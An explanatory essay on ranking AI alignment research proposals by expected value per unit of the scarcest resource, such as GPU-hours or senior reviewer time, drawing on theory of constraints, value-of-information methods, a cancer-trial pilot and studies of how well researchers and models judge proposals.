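# Ranking research proposals by value per unit of the scarcest resource

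## Why the scarcest resource decides the ranking

An organization that cannot do every project can rank them by value per unit of its scarcest resource. It estimates each project's expected value (the average benefit over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), divides that by the amount of the scarcest resource the project would use, and puts the projects with the highest quotients first. The scarcest resource, or binding constraint, is the input whose shortage limits total output, so a little more of it would allow more valuable work.

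The method comes from factory accounting. It matters now to AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because AI systems have begun to supply much of the labor that used to limit research. Research agents are AI systems that propose, code, run or report experiments with little human help. A team whose agents work through the night can still run out of GPU-hours or reviewer hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the chip that trains and runs AI models. Reviewer hours are the time of senior researchers who can judge whether a proposal or a result is sound and important. Adding agents doesn't help with either shortage and may well make both worse.

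### The product-mix problem

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who turned to management, built his "theory of constraints" on the observation that a factory can sell only as much as its slowest stage can process. James R. Martin, a professor emeritus at the University of South Florida, works through a small example derived from Goldratt's 1990 book *The Haystack Syndrome*.

A company makes two products, Y and Z. Both pass through four departments, A to D, each with 2,400 minutes available per week. Customers will buy up to 100 Ys and 50 Zs. After the company has paid for materials, a Y brings in $235 and a Z brings in $300.

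Z looks like the better product on three measures. It earns more per unit and more per dollar of materials ($1.50 against $1.09). A Z also takes 50 minutes of work across the four departments while a Y takes 60, so Z earns more per minute ($6.00 against $3.92). A manager who ranked by any of these measures would make all 50 Zs first and fill the remaining time with Ys.

That manager loses money. Meeting the full demand would take 3,000 minutes in department B, 600 more than are available, while the other three departments have time to spare. A Z takes 30 minutes in B and a Y takes only 15, so Y earns $15.67 per minute of B and Z earns $10. If the company makes its 100 Ys first, they use 1,500 minutes of B and leave 900, enough for 30 Zs, and the week brings in $32,500. If it makes the Zs first, B has time for only 60 Ys and the week brings in $29,100. Running the factory costs $30,000 a week,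 so making the Ys first instead of the Zs turns a $900 loss into a $2,500 profit.

The two plans differ in how department B uses 600 minutes of its week. Each minute moved from Z to Y adds $5.67, so moving all 600 adds $3,400, which is the gap between the plans.

The same arithmetic gives the general rule. Let *v* be a project's value and *r* the amount of the scarce resource it uses. The total value of a set of projects is the sum of *v*, or the sum of (*v*/*r*) × *r*. Each unit of the resource therefore contributes the *v*/*r* of the project that uses it. The organization has a fixed number of units, so it can raise the total only by using them on projects with higher ratios. The accountancy body ACCA teaches its students this rule as maximizing the return per unit of bottleneck resource. Other inputs don't appear in the formula because, by assumption, there is enough of them.

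The factory case is simpler than research in two ways, though neither justifies ranking by total value. First, the company can stop at 30 Zs, whereas 60% of an experiment may be worth nothing. Fitting whole projects into a fixed capacity is a harder problem, known as the knapsack problem. Second, the factory has only one bottleneck. Martin notes that with several, the simple ratio is not enough and the manager needs linear programming, a method for finding the best mix under many limits.

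### Why not value per dollar?

A natural objection is that every input has a price, so we could add up the costs and rank proposals by value per dollar. This depends on whether the organization can turn money into any input it needs, at a known price and in time to matter. If it can, money is the scarcest resource and value per dollar is the right ratio.

ACCA points out that a factory has to pay its workers even on a day when a stopped machine leaves them idle, so over a short period nearly all its costs except materials are fixed. A research group that has leased a cluster for the year and employs a handful of senior scientists is in much the same position, because it has already spent the money. Leaving some GPUs idle saves no money, but if a project ties up a senior scientist for a week, that scientist can't read other work in that time.

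More money doesn't always buy more of the scarcest resource. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, interviewed Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, the company that designs most of the chips in question. His teams' main complaint is that they want higher limits. When he asks for more, he said, chief executive Jensen Huang may answer, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described allocating GPUs inside his company as "pain and suffering". Value per dollar is a sensible guide over three years, when an organization can build data centers and train new reviewers, but not for next month's queue.

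Value per staff hour has a different fault. It counts an hour of work that is now plentiful, such as routine coding, the same as an hour of scarce work. It was a decent measure when the same few people wrote the code, ran the experiments and judged the results, because a project that needed a lot of one kind of work usually needed a lot of all three.

### Why the question arises now

The clearest figures on cheap research labor come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026. The company reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' total working time. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the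 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

OpenAI published newer numbers on November 18. The median reached $2,400 per researcher per day in October, about four times the August figure, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

The agents also succeed more often. Among delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share they completed without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Researchers may have learned what to delegate, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from better models.

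These numbers show that labor has become abundant, not that research has become easy, since running time measures only activity. The agents' skill is also very uneven. Udinmwen reports success on 79% of checks on training runs but failure on 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that serves a model's answers. If all of an organization's projects need complex inference code, its engineers may still be the bottleneck. Agents also take up human attention as they work. In the OpenAI data from the first half of the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

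As automation advances, OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. It also calls compute a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The company's own data fit the claim about compute but don't prove it. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a great deal since 2025, which may explain some of the rise. When OpenAI restricted work on one class of models in August, researchers moved most of the freed GPUs to other models within a week, which is a better sign that other work was waiting for GPU time.

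*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that speed up AI research, treats human labor, compute for experiments and compute for running AI agents as separate inputs. It allows that these inputs may be strong complements, meaning that each is worth little without the others. If agents can help with only part of the research process, for instance because they lack taste, then each agent added while the number of people stays fixed contributes less than the one before.

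The evidence for the human side of the shortage is more anecdotal. One participant in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called human time a "massive binding constraint" and expected the constraint to disappear once models crossed a certain threshold. Two others thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, since AI systems can easily generate many ideas. If they are right, making ideas easier to generate leaves more proposals waiting for review.

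On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Errors are easier to catch in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, than in alignment, where most results have no equivalent check. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes how a laboratory might use millions of agent-hours and still make little progress because its experiments and reviewers cannot keep up with the output.

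That laboratory's problem would be familiar to Goldratt's followers. ACCA warns that when a factory takes on more work than its bottleneck can handle, half-finished goods pile up and delays grow, until the congestion itself looks like a set of new bottlenecks. It advises letting the other machines stand idle some of the time. The equivalent for a research manager is leaving agents switched off. That probably feels wasteful at $2,400 a day, but it is still correct if nobody can read what the agents would produce.

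### Who sets priorities today

As far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell, people still decide what research the laboratories do. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its usage data are consistent with this: high-level planning was only a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced, even as every category of agent work grew between January and August.

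METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, provides a second piece of evidence. In 2026 it assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of agents' research judgment, reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This doesn't show that none of them does, but it comes from an outside assessor and covers four companies, while OpenAI's statement covers one.

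By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. "Leading" here means only that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a person has already chosen the task.

The division of labor matters for ranking because the people who choose projects often also review the results. Comparing proposals takes senior researchers' time, which is one of the two resources most likely to be short. A simple ratio has an advantage over a method that requires long deliberation about every proposal because it uses less of that time.

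### Six proposals, ranked two ways

Take an invented alignment organization with six proposals on its list. The same six will serve for the later calculations too.

Proposal A is interpretability work that traces which internal computations produce a large model's behavior. B replicates published safety results. C is an oversight experiment in which a weaker model judges the work of a stronger one. D is a threat-model paper, a written argument about how an AI system could cause harm. In E, agents search for fixes to a known fault, and each attempt is scored by a benchmark, an automatic test. F studies how pretraining data, the text a model first learns from, shapes its later behavior.

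The values are in arbitrary points, and only their proportions matter. Value per GPU-hour appears per thousand hours to keep the numbers readable.

| Proposal | Expected value | GPU-hours | Reviewer hours | Value per 1,000 GPU-hours | Value per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Interpretability of a large model | 60 | 6,000 | 20 | 10 | 3.0 |
| B. Replication of safety results | 20 | 500 | 25 | 40 | 0.8 |
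| C. Oversight with a weaker judge | 45 | 3,000 | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |
| D. Threat-model paper | 24 | 100 | 40 | 240 | 0.6 |
| E. Agents searching for scored fixes | 30 | 4,000 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| F. Pretraining-data study | 48 | 8,000 | 12 | 6 | 4.0 |

By total value, the order is A, F, C, E, D, B. Per GPU-hour, it is D, B, C, A, E, F. Per reviewer hour, it is E, F, A, C, B, D, which is the GPU order reversed, except that E and F swap places. The order reverses because the proposals need different resources. The threat-model paper needs almost no computing, but its value lies entirely in an argument that someone has to read closely. The search for fixes uses a lot of GPU time, and its results are scored by a benchmark.

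The organization can find out which order applies by comparing demand with capacity, as Martin does with the four departments. All six proposals together need 21,600 GPU-hours and 133 reviewer hours. If the organization has 6,000 GPU-hours and 150 reviewer hours for the coming quarter, it has enough reviewer time but not enough GPU time. If it ranks the proposals by total value, it funds A first, which uses all the GPU-hours and yields 60 points. If it ranks them by value per GPU-hour, it funds D, B and C for 89 points and has 2,400 GPU-hours left, too few for any of the other three. If it mistakenly ranks them by value per reviewer hour, it funds E first and then has room only for B and D, for a total of 74 points.

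Now suppose the organization has 25,000 GPU-hours and only 40 reviewer hours. The reviewer-hour list funds E, F and A, which take 38 hours and yield 138 points. The GPU list would begin with D, spend all 40 hours on it and yield 24. (The list by total value happens to do as well as the reviewer-hour list here, if the organization skips C when it doesn't fit, because the two most valuable proposals need little reviewing.)

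Better value estimates would not have prevented the mistake with D. To lead the reviewer-hour list, the threat-model paper would need an expected value above 200 points, more than eight times the estimate. Other positions are much closer. A and E score 10 and 7.5 points per thousand GPU-hours, so they would tie if E's value were a third higher than estimated.

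## Estimating a project's expected value

The six proposals came with their values given. Estimating such a value starts from the fact that a finding lowers no risk until somebody acts differently because of it. Health economists have built a method on this idea, called value of information, and have used it to compare proposed clinical trials. The basic arithmetic requires only two options and a few probabilities.

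### What a study can be worth

Suppose a laboratory has to choose between two safety methods. Option X yields 50 points for certain. Option Y yields 80 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6, which averages 44. If the laboratory has to choose today, it picks X and gets 50.

A perfect study would show in advance which payoff Y has. Four times in ten the laboratory would switch to Y and get 80, and otherwise it would stay with X and get 50. The average is 62, which is 12 more than the 50 from X, so the study is worth at most 12. If the study has only an even chance of being conclusive, it is worth 6, because the laboratory would still choose X after an inconclusive result. Multiplying three numbers also gives 6: a 0.5 chance of a clear result, a 0.4 chance that a clear result changes the choice, and the 30 points gained by switching.

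Studying an uncertain payoff is valuable only if the result could change the laboratory's choice. If Y's better payoff were 48 instead of 80, the laboratory would never switch to Y, and the study would be worthless. If Y paid 80 nine times in ten, the laboratory would choose Y without a study, and a perfect study would add only 3 points, because it would change the choice to X just one time in ten. The study is worth the most, 15 points, when Y's two payoffs are equally likely and X and Y therefore have the same expected value.

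Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, use a trigger value, the level of an uncertain quantity at which the best decision changes. In their example, a health program is expected to avert 1,868 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death), while the same money spent elsewhere would avert 1,500, so on that evidence the program goes ahead. The trigger value is a response rate of about 7%. The best guess is that 10% of patients respond to treatment, but if fewer than about 7% did, the program would be a mistake. Research that settled the response rate would be worth 59 disability-adjusted life years on average, which justifies spending at most $17,800 on it.

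A less interesting study may be the most valuable one. For HIV self-testing in Malawi, Woods and colleagues found that a study of the program's costs, finished within a year, would save up to 67,000 life years. Research on the program's outcomes would save 12,000, and only if the program was running while the research was done.

### The formula applied to the six proposals

For a research proposal, the calculation becomes:

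Expected value = (chance of a clear result × chance that it changes a decision × benefit of the better decision) − value that would have come anyway

The last term is easiest to handle as a probability. A 25% chance that the same benefit would arrive without the project reduces the project's expected value by 25%. The inputs below, invented like the proposals, give the values used so far.

| Proposal | Clear result | Changes a decision | Benefit (points) | Would come anyway | Expected value |
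|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Interpretability of a large model | 40% | 25% | 800 | 25% | 60 |
| B. Replication of safety results | 80% | 10% | 500 | 50% | 20 |
| C. Oversight with a weaker judge | 60% | 50% | 200 | 25% | 45 |
| D. Threat-model paper | 50% | 8% | 800 | 25% | 24 |
| E. Agents searching for scored fixes | 80% | 50% | 150 | 50% | 30 |
| F. Pretraining-data study | 50% | 20% | 600 | 20% | 48 |

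For C, 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 is 60, and subtracting a quarter for the chance that the world would get the benefit without the project leaves 45. E and F also come to 60 before this deduction, so the expected values of the three projects differ only because that chance differs.

The first column is the chance that an experiment gives a clear result, whether or not it is the result the proposer hopes for. If C shows that a stronger model easily fools the weaker judge, that is a clear result, and a developer who had planned to rely on such judges can drop the plan. The second column is the chance that a clear result would change what someone does. A proposer who can't name the decision that would change, or the person who makes it, has little basis for a high number there.

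### What would have happened anyway

Some of a project's benefit may arrive without it because another group does the work. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value nine grants by a large foundation, and told them to value the grant rather than the project because some of the projects could have found money elsewhere. An organization ranking its own proposals has the same problem when a competitor is likely to run the same experiment soon.

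Later AI systems may also do the work with fewer resources. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on which problems people can leave for later, considers a question with a 50% chance that more than 100 times as much work gets done on it later and a 50% chance of no appreciable extra work. Work done now keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value falls by roughly half. That reduction is small compared with the 40-fold difference in value per GPU-hour between the top and bottom of the six proposals.

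The discount for work that AIs could do later has to apply to every proposal on the list. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* criticizes people who dismiss non-alignment work because aligned AIs can do it later. OpenAI's alignment team, and to some extent Anthropic, plan to hand alignment research to AIs too, so the same reasoning discounts alignment research. If every proposal deserved the same discount, though, the ranking would not change.

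One reason to keep the discount modest is that automated help with safety research may come late. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful) will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The forecast rests on about a week's thought and a model that its author calls highly uncertain. The main argument for it is that capabilities research gets clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. Within alignment, the same reasoning suggests a bigger discount for E, where a benchmark scores every attempt, than for D.

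*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that even a badly incomplete research agenda can direct later AI researchers to a problem they might otherwise neglect. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* names the underlying disagreement, which is whether early work adds to later AI work or multiplies its value. If later AIs do 1,000 units of work and a team does 10 units now, the team contributes about 1% of the total under the additive model. Under the multiplicative model, if the team's 10 units make the later work 5% more useful, they are worth 50 units. Nobody has measured which model is more accurate, and the answer probably varies by project.

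The deduction can decide a close ranking. If the chance that E's benefit would come anyway is one third instead of one half, E's expected value rises by a third, which is enough to tie with A on the GPU list.

### Why panel scores won't do

Many organizations already have an average review-panel score for each proposal, but they can't use it as the value to divide by GPU-hours, because a score from 1 to 5 only puts proposals in order. A proposal that scores 4 isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one that scores 2.

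Dividing a proposal's score by the GPU-hours it needs gives a meaningful ranking only if the scale has a true zero, so that a 4 means twice the value of a 2. For example, a panel might score proposals from 1 to 5, with 5 as the best. One proposal scores 4 and needs 3,000 GPU-hours, and another scores 2 and needs 1,000. The second wins, with 2 points per thousand hours against 1.33. If the panel had numbered its scale from 0 to 4, the scores would be 3 and 1, and the proposals would tie at 1 point per thousand hours. If a 4 really meant 30 points of value and a 2 meant 3, the first would win by 10 to 3. All three sets of numbers are consistent with the panel's judgments. The size of the unit doesn't matter, because multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change the order.

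One way to get such a scale is to ask people how many times better one item is than another. In Sempere's earlier experiment, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, each spent an hour or two comparing 15 documents this way. The documents ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. A paper on Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target) was the reference, with its value set to 1.

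Each researcher's answers linked every document to the reference by several routes, which can give different values because people contradict themselves. One participant's chain of answers made one document 400 times as valuable as another, but the same person said 33 times when comparing the two directly. The method therefore takes the geometric mean of the values from all the routes. If two chains of comparisons make a document 60 and 20 times as valuable as the reference, and a direct comparison makes it 25 times as valuable, the estimate is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) addresses the statistics of this kind of problem.

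In the later experiment on grants, participants gave ranges instead of single numbers and used two methods, and even then one person's two ranges for the same grant often failed to overlap. Some found it less painful simply to divide 100 units of value among the grants. This also gives a ratio scale and is much quicker, so for six proposals it may be the better choice. (How accurate any of these judgments prove is a separate matter.)

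The reference can also be something outside the list. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked people with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one extra technical alignment researcher. The 50 usable answers gave a median of $125,000 per researcher. Readers could then check the implied exchange rates, and one calculated that it would take 93 typical policy staff to improve US AI policy by five percentage points. Others objected that nobody knew what five percentage points of policy meant. This is a fair complaint, because a ratio between two vague quantities is also vague.

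Models of AI safety field-building (programs that bring people into the field) use a more elaborate unit, the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning and at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model. The models use multipliers to convert other work into this unit. A professor counts as ten scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one, and more relevant topics count for more. A program's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years with the program minus the number without it.

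Which programs come out ahead depends partly on a single multiplier, the yearly change in the value of research. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now. If research becomes 20% more valuable each year, one research year today is worth only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now.

The unit has the advantage of using participants and hours, which can be counted, unlike catastrophes averted. But it measures research labor. This is useful for comparing a workshop with a fellowship, but much less so for comparing A with C in an organization where agents supply plenty of labor, since a proposal isn't better because it uses more labor.

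### The SWOG pilot

Formal estimates of this kind are rare even in medicine. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* (Morton, Tuffaha and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 78 studies of how groups set research priorities and found only six that used purely quantitative methods.

The fullest practical test took place at SWOG, a large American network that runs cancer trials with funding from the National Cancer Institute. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) estimated the value of nine proposed trials between February 2015 and December 2016. Members of SWOG's executive committee, which decides which proposals go to the institute for funding, scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5 before and after seeing its estimated value. Twelve of the committee's roughly 15 members answered the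 closing survey.

For each trial, the team built a small model of how patients fare and simulated the trial's possible results. It then compared patients' health and costs under the decisions that would follow with their health and costs under decisions based on existing evidence, and scaled up to all the patients likely to face the decision over ten years. To save time, the team drew on the assumptions behind each proposal's planned sample size and on how often past SWOG trials had succeeded. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Minimal Modeling Value of Information Analyses* (Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues, 2015) reports that this took one researcher less than a week per proposal. The usual process takes several months, according to PCORI, the institute that paid for the project. Bennette and colleagues developed the shortcut on nine older proposals, and it worked for eight of them.

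These are the nine trials in order of estimated value:

| Trial | Value ($ billion) | Patients to enroll | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown primary | 16.4 | 600 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder | 2.4 | 616 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast | 2.4 | 276 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic | 0.73 | 132 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast | −0.033 | 60 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast | −0.067 | 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
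| Gastric | −1.1 | 219 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal | −1.1 | 86 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal | −2.1 | 102 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Eight of the nine scores changed, seven of them for the worse, and the change in the rankings was statistically significant, but no decision to approve or reject a proposal changed. The trial with by far the highest estimated value kept its score of 4.00, which was the worst of the nine before the estimates and tied for the worst after. A colorectal trial with an estimated value of minus $1.1 billion ended up tied for the best. Carlson and colleagues found no significant link between the size of an estimate and the size of the change in score. No control group scored the proposals twice without seeing estimates, so some of the changes may have come from rescoring alone.

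The committee never saw value per unit of a scarce resource, but it can be roughly calculated from the table. If patients willing to enroll were the limit, the bladder trial would offer $3.9 million per patient, and the breast trial, which has the same total value, would offer $8.7 million. The pancreatic trial would also rank above the bladder trial, at $5.5 million per patient, even though its total value is less than a third as large.

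A decision-maker who can ignore a useless study can't lose by having it, but SWOG's values could be negative because the team assumed that doctors would choose treatments on health benefits alone. A successful trial might then lead doctors to adopt a drug that cost more than its benefits were worth. Investigators complained that they were being penalized for drug prices they didn't control, so the team added a version without treatment costs. Others complained that the estimates disadvantaged rare cancers, so the team added values per patient.

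In the closing survey, half the respondents agreed that the estimates helped, 42% were neutral and 8% said the estimates hindered them. 42% wanted SWOG to adopt the estimates, 41% were neutral and 17% were against. A few committee members skipped the training or the evaluation. Carlson and colleagues mention an earlier British pilot with a similar outcome, in which committees found the results interesting and potentially useful but didn't change their decisions.

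### When the benefit is a smaller chance of catastrophe

An alignment organization could copy SWOG's procedure almost unchanged. Someone builds a quick model from the proposal, the proposer checks the inputs, and reviewers record a score before they see the estimate. The organization can also use its own record of how often past projects gave a clear result. SWOG's experts had trouble stating their uncertainty from scratch, and alignment researchers will probably find it no easier.

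Benefits are harder to estimate in alignment than in medicine. SWOG could look up how many patients get bladder cancer each year, and health economists have a standard, though disputed, price for a year of healthy life. In alignment, the benefit of a better decision is often a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so there is no past record to check the estimate against.

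Sempere tried such an estimate for GovAI, a research center on AI governance. Sempere assumed a 12% chance that someone builds AI of general human ability before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it is built in Britain, and a 90% chance that, if it is built in Britain, the company DeepMind builds it. Sempere also assumed that GovAI's work would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by this 5-point increase gives a reduction in risk of 0.16 percentage points, or 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Sempere reports 8.1 basis points, apparently after multiplying by the original 50% as well.

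The slip is a reason to write such numbers down, because anyone with a calculator can find it, whereas readers have no way to check a reviewer's 4 out of 5. Sempere also identifies the most important input, the five-point improvement, and says that a better estimate could be anywhere from under half a point to more than five. The final estimate is proportional to this input, so it could easily be ten times too high.

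Ranking proposals is easier than estimating their absolute value, because an error shared by all of them cancels. Suppose 100 points represent a one-basis-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If the true reduction is a tenth of that, the value of all six proposals falls by the same factor and their order stays the same. *My cost effectiveness unit* (2026), a post about comparing donations to AI safety, recommends such narrow comparisons where possible. The absolute value matters when the organization is deciding whether to run any of the six or spend the money on something else. It also matters when proposals reduce risk in such different ways that no single conversion from points to risk applies to all of them.

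According to the same post, average and marginal value typically differ by a factor of 1.5 to 50. In its illustrative figures, the average dollar given to AI safety nonprofits does ten times as much good as the next dollar would. The column should hold only the value that one more project adds, so a proposer who claims a share of everything interpretability might achieve is confusing average value with marginal value.

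There is also a strong case against using numbers. *My cost effectiveness unit* argues that most people are so bad at estimating these inputs that their errors will affect the ranking more than real differences between projects. The post also shows how to judge when a gap is large enough to trust. Suppose a value is the product of four independent inputs, and for each there is an even chance that the truth lies within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate. A project that looks 2.1 times as good as another then has a 75% chance of being better. By the same calculation, A's lead over E on the GPU list (10 to 7.5) gives it about a 60% chance of being better. If each input is uncertain by a factor of two, which seems more realistic for alignment, a project needs to look about seven times as good to reach 75%.

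Estimating also takes time. Sempere's exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, counting the organizer's time. At that rate the six proposals would take 16 to 29 hours, and if senior reviewers did all of it, that would use a large part of the 40 hours they have for the quarter. The organization can save time by applying value of information to the estimates themselves, refining only those whose errors could change which proposals it funds. With 6,000 GPU-hours, it funds B, C and D. If D turned out to be worthless, B and C would still yield 65 points against A's 60, so D's estimate doesn't need refining. A would have to be worth more than 89 points to displace all three, about half as much again as its current estimate. An error of that size is quite possible, so A's estimate is worth checking again.

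## How well people and models judge proposals in advance

If misjudging A's value by half can change what the organization funds, the usual size of such errors matters. Researchers have mostly studied these errors by checking whether two experts agree about the same proposal, and less often by carrying out the proposals and comparing the results with the predictions. Agreement is much easier to measure, but two experts who agree can both be wrong.

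### Do alignment researchers agree?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, ran the closest test for alignment research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments, using the questions behind real proposals from a research fellowship at Anthropic. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them scored each proposal. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

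Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed about which of two was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement. Afterwards, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair, who had talked separately, 49% of the time. Judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about before discussion did slightly better, with 59% agreement. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for strongly confident judgments made after discussion, which covered 65 of the 353 comparisons.

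The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and they are easier still. A pair qualified only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. The estimate is rough because often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the two scores being compared came from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

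Agreement understates accuracy if people make mistakes independently. Suppose each of two reviewers picks the better proposal 80% of the time. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time, the same rate as for confident judgments after a discussion. By the same calculation, 53% agreement would mean each reviewer is right about 62% of the time. But researchers who read the same papers and trained in the same places also share mistakes, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals, so we can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

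The recorded discussions suggest some reasons why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and a shared formula for value might reduce such disagreements. The most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would still work in new settings. Talking may reveal these differences but won't necessarily settle them.

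Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. At that pace, four researchers would need a combined four hours to score and discuss the six invented proposals, compared with 16 to 29 hours for Sempere's method. Ten minutes is a short time to judge a research plan, and more reading might well raise agreement.

### Models as judges

A model that could predict these preferences would save a lot of reviewer hours. Baig and colleagues tested several models on the 92 pairs, and they matched the researchers' choices between 41% and 60% of the time. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was the only one to beat chance by more than the margin of error, about 10 points either way. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum.

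Some of the failures look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When the researchers hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

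Skill at other work doesn't seem to carry over to judging proposals. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance at choosing between two alignment proposals, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models, because the human answers come from researchers who had talked to a colleague, while each model judged alone.

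All of these scores measure agreement with ten researchers. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, measured how well models predicted the speed at which papers gathered citations. Models did badly at that too, although the paper says citations may be a poor measure of quality. The weakness may be specific to judging which work is worthwhile, because *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model beats human experts at designing experiments for a problem somebody else has chosen.

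### What happened when agents ran every experiment

Kanke's study of research agents goes further because agents attempted every proposal, including the ones ranked last. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. The model estimated the probability that each experiment would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the five. One refusal left 415 proposed experiments. Other agents ran 412 of them to completion, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU for each. Three models then audited the results and ranked each set of five by research value.

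The experiment that the proposing agent ranked first was also the auditors' favorite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% expected for a random pick, so the agents seem to have some ability to judge their proposals. But picking the experiment that the agent had written down first worked about as well. The agents' ranking beat that rule by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), and the two picks were the same experiment in 47% of the sets. Perhaps the agents' judgment mostly affects which idea they write down first, and the ranking adds little. Their top-ranked experiments were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new all at once.

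Even the 38% may overstate how well the agents judged. They tended to rank safe experiments highest, and 47% of their first choices passed their thresholds, compared with 29% of their last choices. The auditors, who saw the outcomes before ranking, also preferred experiments that had passed, mostly because those gave clearer evidence. An organization that ranked its proposals this way could fill its queue with obvious next steps. Models had drawn up lists of obvious follow-ups from the paper alone, and 61% of the experiments that agents wrote down first were on those lists.

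The forecasts did better. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five plans did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. Averaging the probabilities of all six models gave 0.179. A proposer's own forecast therefore deserves no special weight, and an average of outside forecasts takes little work to get.

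Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, while a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive.

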